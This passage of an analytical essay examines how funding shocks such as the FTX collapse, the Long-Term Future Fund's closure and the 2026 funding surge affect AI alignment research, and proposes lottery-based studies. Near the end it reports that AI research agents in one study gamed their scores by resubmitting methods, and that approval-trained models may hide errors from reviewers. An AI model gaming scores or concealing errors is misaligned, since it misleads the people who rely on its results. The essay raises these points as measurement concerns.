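Others had the money but decided not to use it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, had received $1.25 million from FTX. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It hadn't spent most of the grant, and other supporters were happy to cover the gap. By 2024 it had returned the money, less legal and administrative expenses. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX funds after a settlement. According to a court document quoted in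 a forum thread started by Habryka, suing many of the smaller recipients who got FTX money through another charity would not have been worth the cost.

Grantees who had been paid might therefore still have had to stop work or save money in case FTX's lawyers demanded the grant back. An investigator who looked only at whether the money had arrived would miss this.

Nobody seems to have surveyed the affected grantees about their research. *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, by Sleegers and Moss, reports attitudes after the collapse among people in the effective altruism movement, which had close links to the fund. It can't show how many projects stopped, shrank or found another funder.

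### Who filled the gap, and who paid for it

Open Philanthropy quickly invited applications from Future Fund grantees in its own fields. They could apply if they were still owed money or wanted to set aside money they had received so they could return it. Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees with career plans, and listed its support for organisations separately. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered emergency grants of less than $10,000.

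But Open Philanthropy also became stricter with everyone else. In November 2022 it paused most new grants for reducing long-term risks, including those from AI. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, explained its new standard in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (January 2023). The foundation had ranked its grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and decided how far down the list it could afford to go. Karnofsky estimated that only about 55 per cent of the foundation's own recent spending in these areas would have qualified. He still expected its total spending there to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder.

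There were other reasons besides FTX. Open Philanthropy's main donors had made their money from Facebook, whose parent company's shares had fallen, and more people were seeking grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, faced similar pressure. It had received about 45 per cent of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy. In their grant report *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say the fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, and that the new standard would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year. By mid-2023 it had put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that still qualified. Applications had meanwhile risen from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. Former FTX grantees may account for some of that rise, but so may the release of ChatGPT, which came less than three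 weeks after FTX's bankruptcy.

The collapse therefore hurt people who had never received FTX money. If Open Philanthropy took over the funding of a strong FTX project, a weaker applicant elsewhere may have gone unfunded, and the field would have lost that applicant's research instead. Suppose FTX grantees' output fell by 20 per cent and other researchers' fell by 8 per cent because surviving funders had become stricter. A difference-in-differences comparison of the two groups would put the effect of the collapse at only about 13 per cent. The estimate would move closer to zero as surviving funders shifted more money from other researchers to FTX grantees, even if the subfield as a whole lost just as much.

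### A better comparison within the Future Fund

Comparing grantees with one another would avoid some of these problems. The fund usually approved grants recommended by its outside grantmakers within 72 hours, so whether a researcher had been paid by November depended largely on when somebody proposed the grant. A study could compare researchers who had been paid by August with similar researchers who were still owed their money. Both groups had impressed the same funder and faced the same market for new grants. Early recipients might still have been better known, and the study would need to separate those who froze or returned their money from those who spent it.

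The fund also ran something close to a randomised experiment. It gave more than 100 people their own grant budgets, usually starting at $100,000, and let more than 50 others recommend grants without a budget. Beckstead and colleagues say they partly randomised who took part in which programme. Chance therefore partly determined which researchers knew someone with a budget, and those researchers would have been more likely to get FTX money and so more exposed to the collapse.

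Making this comparison would require the original lists and some record of who knew whom. More than half of the people with budgets had made no grants by June, which would weaken the comparison, and many researchers probably knew people in both groups.

The small sample is the bigger obstacle. If the 76 AI grants went to 76 different researchers and half of them lost their funding, then under the assumptions used for the Fast Grants, a study could only detect an effect of at least about 1.9 papers per person over two years. A grant for a student's summer project could hardly have an effect that large.

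The FTX fund also lasted less than nine months, so many of its projects were new and grantees had very little time to build anything that the collapse could destroy. For Levine's group or a newly funded student, the natural "before" period includes time both before and after the FTX money arrived. A fall from the summer 2022 level might only be a return to the 2021 level.

### The slow decline of the Long-Term Future Fund

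The Long-Term Future Fund survived the collapse of FTX, but EA Funds, the organisation that ran it, closed it in August 2026. By EA Funds' count, the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 onwards. According to Manifund, it gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants a year, but only $1.2 million in 20 grants in 2025.

The fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed, three times what it had given in 2025, so a lack of money can't fully explain the fall of nearly four-fifths in a year. Its managers worked on it part-time, and they blamed the closure partly on institutional obstacles to funding individuals, companies and work close to policy.

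Funding had also become less certain in 2024, when Open Philanthropy began to move away from supporting the fund, according to informal notes by Austin and others at Manifold Markets, a forecasting company.

Some of the fall may also be due to missing data. The fund's public database showed $0.69 million of grants for 2026, while EA Funds' chart showed $1.52 million. The database figure had more than doubled in two weeks as staff added old grants.

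The decline had little to do with the prospects of alignment research, which was growing rapidly, so it is a useful test of whether funding limits the research. But researchers had time to react. Some who would once have applied to the fund will have gone to other funders, taken jobs or never tried, and they won't appear in its records as people who lost funding.

The loss was also tiny compared with funding for the rest of the field. The fund gave about $4 million less in 2025 than in a typical earlier year, around 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety and related work that year. The loss mattered more to people seeking a few months' salary, because many large funders don't make such small grants. BlueDot Impact began to fill that gap in 2026. By November it had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, almost all of them that year. They averaged about $7,000,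 too little to replace many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, which typically ranged from $10,000 to $150,000.

The closure cut off very little funding. The fund is passing roughly $2.8 million to existing applicants, mostly through a new joint grant round called Lightcone Commons, which took over pending applications from people who agreed. Another $0.9 million or so is going to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and a similar purpose. Treating August 2026 as the date of a funding shock would therefore be misleading, because many applicants moved to Lightcone Commons, which is expected to give away about $45 million.

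An investigator could use people whom the fund narrowly turned down as a comparison group. The Long-Term Future Fund has published fictionalised descriptions of grants that it only just accepted or rejected, so its managers could evidently identify such cases, but the real names would have to come from its private files. Because the fund made only 20 grants in 2025, the useful comparisons would come from earlier years. They would measure the effect of receiving a grant rather than the damage done by the fund's decline.

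### How the cases compare

| Case | Abruptness | Dose | Independent of research prospects? | Possible comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment loses its advocate, November 2023 | Sudden, though one source says the shortage was older | Unknown without OpenAI's budgets | Probably, in part | Other OpenAI research teams |
| Superalignment dissolved, May 2024 | Followed months of decline | About 25 people reassigned | Doubtful | Other OpenAI research teams |
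| Later OpenAI teams, 2024 and 2026 | Sudden, as far as outsiders can tell | Unknown | Unclear | No good one |
| FTX Future Fund, November 2022 | Sudden | Up to a grantee's whole income | Yes | Grantees already paid |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2025–26 | Gradual | Large for small projects, about 1% for the field | Mostly | Narrowly rejected applicants |

FTX is, in theory, the best of these cases. Its AI grantees are still worth surveying, since they could say what they stopped doing and who, if anyone, replaced the money. A survey would depend on memory, but it could count abandoned projects, which no publication database can do. The May 2024 dissolution is much better known, but we would learn less from it about resources because the team lost its leaders, its independence and its research priorities at the same time.

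### Would a gain have the opposite effect?

Even if a loss could be measured perfectly, a gain of the same size would probably not have an equal and opposite effect, partly because each extra dollar tends to add less than the one before. Suppose a subfield has $2 million a year and an elasticity of 0.36, as in the invented example of subfield A. Another $1 million would raise its output by about 16 per cent, while losing $1 million would cut it by about 22 per cent. When Open Philanthropy ranked its past grants, it sometimes judged parts of one grant separately, since the first $1 million might do much more good than the next.

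Other differences come from how people react. A company can break up a team in a day but may take a year to assemble one. People also keep what they have learned, so if a funder pays to train 20 researchers and then withdraws, some will find other jobs in alignment, and the subfield may stay larger than it was before the money came. But a student who has dropped out of a PhD may not return when funding recovers, just as many laboratory staff didn't return after delays to NIH grants.

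A subfield that loses funding can keep more of its researchers by cutting pay. If its money falls by 40 per cent and pay falls by 20 per cent, it can still afford 75 per cent of them. After FTX collapsed, Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, considered offering much lower stipends so that projects could better survive funding shocks, though he worried about losing talented people. Goolsbee found that scientists' pay rises when research funding grows, but researchers may accept a rise more readily than a cut. Those with offers from AI companies might leave instead, and the subfield would then lose more of its experienced people than the fall in its budget suggests.

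Rescue funding also makes losses look smaller. The FTX collapse was so public that other funders set up programmes for affected grantees within weeks. A researcher whose grant isn't renewed gets no such help, so an elasticity estimated from FTX grantees would probably be too low for ordinary cuts. It would also be a poor guide to the effect of new money, because hiring a new team requires finding suitable people, whereas a rescue only has to keep an existing team together.

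## What study could separate resources from checkability, and can the 2026 funding surge supply it?

The collapse of FTX hit several subfields at once, and MATS grew fastest where research already looked promising, so neither can show whether funding has less effect when results are hard to check. A study that could show this would compare how output responds to funding shocks of similar size in two subfields, one where results are easy to check and one where they are hard to check. Nobody seems to have done this. Enough money is now flowing into AI safety to make it worth trying, but the effect of funding would be hard to isolate because the money is reaching most subfields together, just as AI systems have started to do part of the research.

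### Two subfields, one dose

Suppose interpretability and agent foundations both get six times their earlier resources. If the elasticity of output is 0.36 in both, as in the example of subfield A, the output of each will rise by about 90 per cent. If money helps only where other people can check the results, output will still rise by about 90 per cent in interpretability but will not rise in agent foundations.

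The subfields need to receive proportionally similar funding increases. Going from $1 million to $6 million a year is equivalent to going from $50 million to $300 million, since both are sixfold increases. The money may still be harder to spend in a small subfield if only a few dozen people can do the work, so the investigator should also record how many researchers each subfield hired and how much computing power it bought.

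| Interpretability | Agent foundations | Most likely reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises equally | Resources limit both | The measure of output counts worthless work |
| Rises | Rises less, or not at all | Money achieves less where checking is hard | Nobody to hire, or raters who miss real progress |
| Rises | Rises more | The richer subfield has diminishing returns | Relabelling in agent foundations |
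| Flat | Flat | Something else limits both, such as experienced staff | The study was too small or too short |

An equal response to funding would support Christiano's view only if the study measured the quality of research as well as the number of papers, since Yudkowsky also expects money to produce more papers. Even an equal rise in good research would not rule out a fixed advantage from checkability, because comparing changes cannot detect a constant difference.

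A weaker response in agent foundations would be harder to explain, because interpretability also has more commercial uses and more newcomers. A second comparison within one subfield would help. For example, a funder could give similar grants to interpretability teams that test narrow claims about single features and to teams that try to show they have found everything dangerous in a model. It could also give similar grants to theorists trying to prove an existing conjecture and to theorists looking for the right definitions, a task that Resolution suggests may be the hardest part of mathematics.

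### How large the shocks would have to be

Suppose a subfield's yearly log output varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each year's variation is independent of the last. The difference between the average of three years before a grant and three years after it then has a standard error of

0.3 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.25

With an elasticity of 0.36, doubling a subfield's resources raises its log output by 0.25, which is no larger than the standard error. A sixfold increase raises it by 0.64, or 2.6 standard errors.

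Alignment is growing so fast that a study needs a comparison group, but using one adds noise. Subtracting the change in one equally noisy subfield raises the standard error to 0.35, so the sixfold rise amounts to only 1.9 standard errors. Averaging four comparison subfields would lower the error to 0.27, though four suitable ones may not exist. A study of a single subfield can therefore detect the effects of only very large shocks.

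A comparison between two funded subfields also has a standard error of 0.35. In the extreme case, where the elasticity is 0.36 in the easy-to-check subfield and zero in the hard-to-check one, a study of one pair would detect the difference less than half the time, even if funding rose sixfold. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would take three such pairs, or about 15 if funding only doubled. If the hard-to-check subfield had half the other's elasticity, even a sixfold rise would require about nine pairs, which is more subfields than alignment has.

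The figure of 0.3 is a guess and probably too low for small subfields. Silva counted about eight agent foundations papers in 2025. If papers appear at random at that rate, chance alone gives yearly log output a standard deviation of about 0.35. Good years also tend to follow good years, so three years of data contain less information than the formula assumes.

Studying teams instead of whole subfields would provide more data. Suppose each team's log output varies by 0.6 a year, and a study follows equal numbers of funded and unfunded teams in each of two subfields. In the same extreme case, each of the four groups would need about 120 teams if the grants doubled budgets, but only about 18 if they raised budgets sixfold. A few dozen small teams whose budgets grew sixfold would therefore be more informative than a couple of hundred whose budgets doubled.

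### The surge of 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The foundation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 figure. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

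Other funders are growing too. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to go from nothing in 2025 to $250 million in 2026, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, to go from $60 million to $200 million. All the funders in Manifund's table add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, some money is counted twice, and the totals cover AI safety as a whole. By November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants.

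The sixfold rise in Coefficient Giving's commitments overstates the increase in spending so far, because grantees spend the money over several years. Redwood Research's latest grant, for example, is worth more than $70 million over two years. If grantees spend every commitment evenly over three years, and Coefficient Giving also committed $168 million in each of the two years before 2024, spending would rise from $168 million in 2024 to about $506 million in 2026. At an elasticity of 0.36, this threefold increase would raise log output by 0.40, compared with 0.64 for a sixfold increase. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money may take years to deploy because there are too few grantmakers.

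Researchers could also see the surge coming. In March, Hazell (2026) predicted in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that funders would soon be directing more than $1 billion a year, and anyone who believed this could have started planning a new organisation. Individual grants were harder to foresee, which makes their dates more useful to an investigator than the date of the surge. For example, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The grant was to set up an institute encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

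A more serious problem is that AI progress increases both funding and research output. Coefficient Giving says it sped up partly because AI agents had become good at writing code, which also makes many alignment experiments quicker. The next wave of money may be even more closely tied to AI progress. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), it depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. Better models would tend to raise the value of those shares, and so of the donations, in the same months as they made research easier.

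Most subfields are getting more money, so hardly any unfunded group is left for comparison. An investigator could instead compare subfields whose resources rose ninefold with those that saw a threefold rise. But Coefficient Giving gives the most money to the work it is most confident in, so the ninefold group would probably contain the research that grantmakers expected to succeed anyway.

### Resolution

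The surge has produced one very large shock to theoretical research. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the money into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and says no large alignment organisation has focused on theory before.

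Part of this is people moving between organizations. Resolution's founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study neural networks. If Resolution reached 60 staff and 20 of them would otherwise have done similar work for their old employers, it would have added only 40 researchers to the field. UK AISI and Timaeus would also make poor comparison groups, since they lost people to Resolution.

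The grant also covers too many subfields to count as a shock to any one of them. Resolution is interested in scalable oversight, learning theory and agent foundations, among other areas, and intends to combine theory with experiments. But it plans to give each area's research director considerable autonomy, so an investigator could ask for separate budgets and staff lists. The study should count only the base grant as the funding shock, because hiring will probably go better if the early research goes well, and the extra $52 million could therefore be a result of Resolution's progress as well as a cause.

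Resolution also disputes the idea that theory is hard to check. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which automated research is promising. They are right that other people can check a proof, and may soon be able to do so with very little effort. But someone still has to judge whether the proof's assumptions hold for real AI systems, and Resolution expects its own proofs to concern simplified cases that also need experimental tests. It would be better for an investigator to measure how accurately experts judge each kind of result than to assume that theoretical work is hard to check.

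### When AI does the research

AI agents are now a research resource, and they are easiest to use where a computer can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score based on several benchmarks. It could then study the other agents' results and try again.

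For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

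An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. One hour of a researcher's time therefore costs as much as about 37 hours of an agent's, and a grant buys much more work in a subfield with good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

This could badly mislead a study of the two subfields. Suppose that AI agents raise interpretability's output by 50 per cent relative to agent foundations over the study period. This would add 0.41 to the difference in log output, nearly two-thirds of the 0.64 that a sixfold rise in funding would produce in the extreme case. The investigator might conclude that extra money for human researchers achieves little in agent foundations, when AI agents had caused most of the difference. Theory may not fall that far behind, because AI models have started to solve real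 mathematical problems, as Resolution points out.

A supporter of the checkability view could reply that they predicted this, since research labour became cheap for everyone and only the checkable subfields could make full use of it. An investigator could test this claim separately when a company releases a model that is much better at research, because every subfield can buy access on the same day at the same price and no funder has chosen which of them will benefit. If output then rises most in the subfields that raters had already judged easiest to check, that would be good evidence that checkability affects what AI labour can achieve. The main alternative explanation would be that those subfields involve more programming.

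AI-written research also makes output harder to measure. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, most often an agent resubmitting the same method hoping to score higher by chance. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder to spot in the work of models trained to win human approval, because the training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Human raters might then overrate AI-written papers most in the subfields where checking is hardest, which would make funding appear to have produced more progress there than it did.

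### The UK Alignment Project

Competitive grant rounds avoid some of these problems, because winners and losers apply at the same time and can use the same AI tools. The best existing example is the Alignment Project, in which UK AISI funded 60 of 101 shortlisted proposals. The applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the winning projects cover both theory and experiments.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* suggests that good records exist. Applicants had to name their proposal's research area before anyone knew the project's results. Reviewers judged first-stage applications on five criteria, including feasibility and the strength of the team. Staff who had helped the shortlisted applicants did not sit on the final panel. UK AISI planned to pay grantees monthly, after they had reported on their progress, so its accounts should show when each project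 spent its money. However, each funder could score proposals by its own criteria, so there may be no single ranking.

Some of the winners also received grants only because more money arrived late. The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money paid for more of the projects that had already passed review and did not affect the selection process. The average project received about £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution was enough for about 12. If UK AISI funded projects in order of merit, those 12 were the lowest-ranked winners and would have gone unfunded without OpenAI's money. Comparing them with the highest-ranked losers would be a good near-miss comparison, though a very small one.

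The whole round is too small to compare subfields. Suppose half of the 101 shortlisted proposals were easy to check and half were hard, and both halves had the same success rate. Under the assumptions used earlier for the Fast Grants, the study could detect an effect of about 2.4 papers per project within each half. To detect a difference between the two effects, it would need them to differ by at least 3.4 papers, more than the three an average applicant would write. Detecting a difference of one paper would take about 12 rounds of the same size.

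UK AISI had planned to open its next funding round in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely this year. An investigator would therefore have to combine results from several funders, who would need to classify proposals in the same way. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* could provide the categories. It lists them roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, but someone would still have to rate their checkability.

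The surge also gives rejected applicants many more places to apply. If half of them win similar grants elsewhere, the study will need four times as many applicants.

### Awards by lottery

A funder could create a better comparison by using a lottery to choose among applications of similar quality. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, does this for its Small Research Grants. Its fellows decide which applications are good enough, and a lottery picks the winners from the 60 per cent or so that pass. Since the lottery began, applications have risen from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, so the latest lottery probably had about 660 entrants.

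In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) estimated that a trial of grant lotteries would need 264 funded projects to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. If funders accepted a fifth of applications, the trial would need 1,320 applications, which would take a large British health funder more than seven years to collect.

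Stafford and colleagues wanted to know whether lotteries choose better projects than committees do, so only funded projects counted. A study of the effect of money can also follow the entrants who lose the lottery. If output has a standard deviation of three papers, as before, such a study could detect an effect of 1.2 papers with only 264 entrants, half of them winners. Detecting a difference of 1.2 papers between the effects in easy- and hard-to-check subfields would take four times as many, about 1,050. The Alignment Project attracted over 800 applications in one round, so several funders working together might reach that number within a few years if enough of the proposals were worth funding.

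The Austrian programme 1000 Ideas also uses a lottery. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, reports that about a quarter of its grant holders said their projects had failed to meet their original aims. Most still had no difficulty publishing, so counting papers would have made many failures look like successes. Citations also varied more among these projects than among those in the Austrian Science Fund's ordinary programmes. Wider variation makes an average effect harder to detect, and the main benefit might come from a few great successes.

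### A protocol for the next wave

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 gives investigators some warning of the next increase in funding. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares and that its seven co-founders plan to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Investigators still have time to collect data before the money arrives, although some alignment researchers will change their plans early in anticipation of it.

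1. Save dated copies of the public grant databases now. Ask funders to keep every application, score and ranking, including those of rejected applicants, and ask applicants for permission to follow their later work.
2. Collect yearly spending from 2024 onwards from as many teams as possible, with separate figures for staff, computing power and AI agents. Include company teams if they will cooperate.
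3. Choose at least three pairs of research areas before the new money arrives, each with one area that is easier to check than the other. Measure checkability by testing how well experts judge older results that later evidence has settled.
4. Publish the outcomes and the analysis in advance. These could be hiring and spending after six months, papers and substantial forum posts after 18 months and three years, and the share of work that experts place in the top tenth. Treat two elasticities as equal only if the 95 per cent range for their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, because a small study that finds no difference proves very little.
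5. From spring 2027, award some grants by lottery among proposals that reviewers can't separate, drawing lots separately for the easy- and hard-to-check areas. Favour grants that are large compared with a team's existing budget.
6. Have experts rate the resulting work blind, with the older results from step 3 mixed in to measure the raters' accuracy.

This plan would produce spending figures by the end of 2027, a first count of papers in late 2028, and the three-year results in 2030.

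### Objections to randomising

A lottery should do little harm to the quality of funded projects if it covers only close calls, though some funders will worry that it gives money to weaker ones. Azoulay and colleagues found that rankings near the NIH's funding line did not predict success, and *TASTE* reports similar trouble telling proposals apart.

Rejecting a good proposal to create a comparison group is harder to justify when the funder has enough money to support it. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is now its main constraint, though it still expects to turn down good proposals. A funder with enough money could fund everyone and randomise only the starting dates. But if a two-year grant adds 1.2 papers at a steady rate, starting six months late reduces output by only 0.3 papers in that period, and detecting an effect a quarter of the size would take 16 times as many applicants.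 Staggered starts are therefore better for measuring hiring than for measuring research. They should also be limited to new grants, since Tham and colleagues found that late renewals drove staff out of laboratories that relied on one grant.

Time is a more fundamental objection. According to Resolution, superintelligence could arrive within the next few years, in which case a result in 2030 might be too late to use. A funder who agrees should still save the data, which takes little effort, but might reasonably decide that a lottery isn't worth running.

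Lotteries also provide little evidence about the largest grants. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, not through applications. No funder would award $160 million by lottery. A lottery would measure the effect of an extra grant on a borderline team, but to learn what Resolution's money achieves, an investigator would have to rely on the budgets and staff records of its separate research divisions.
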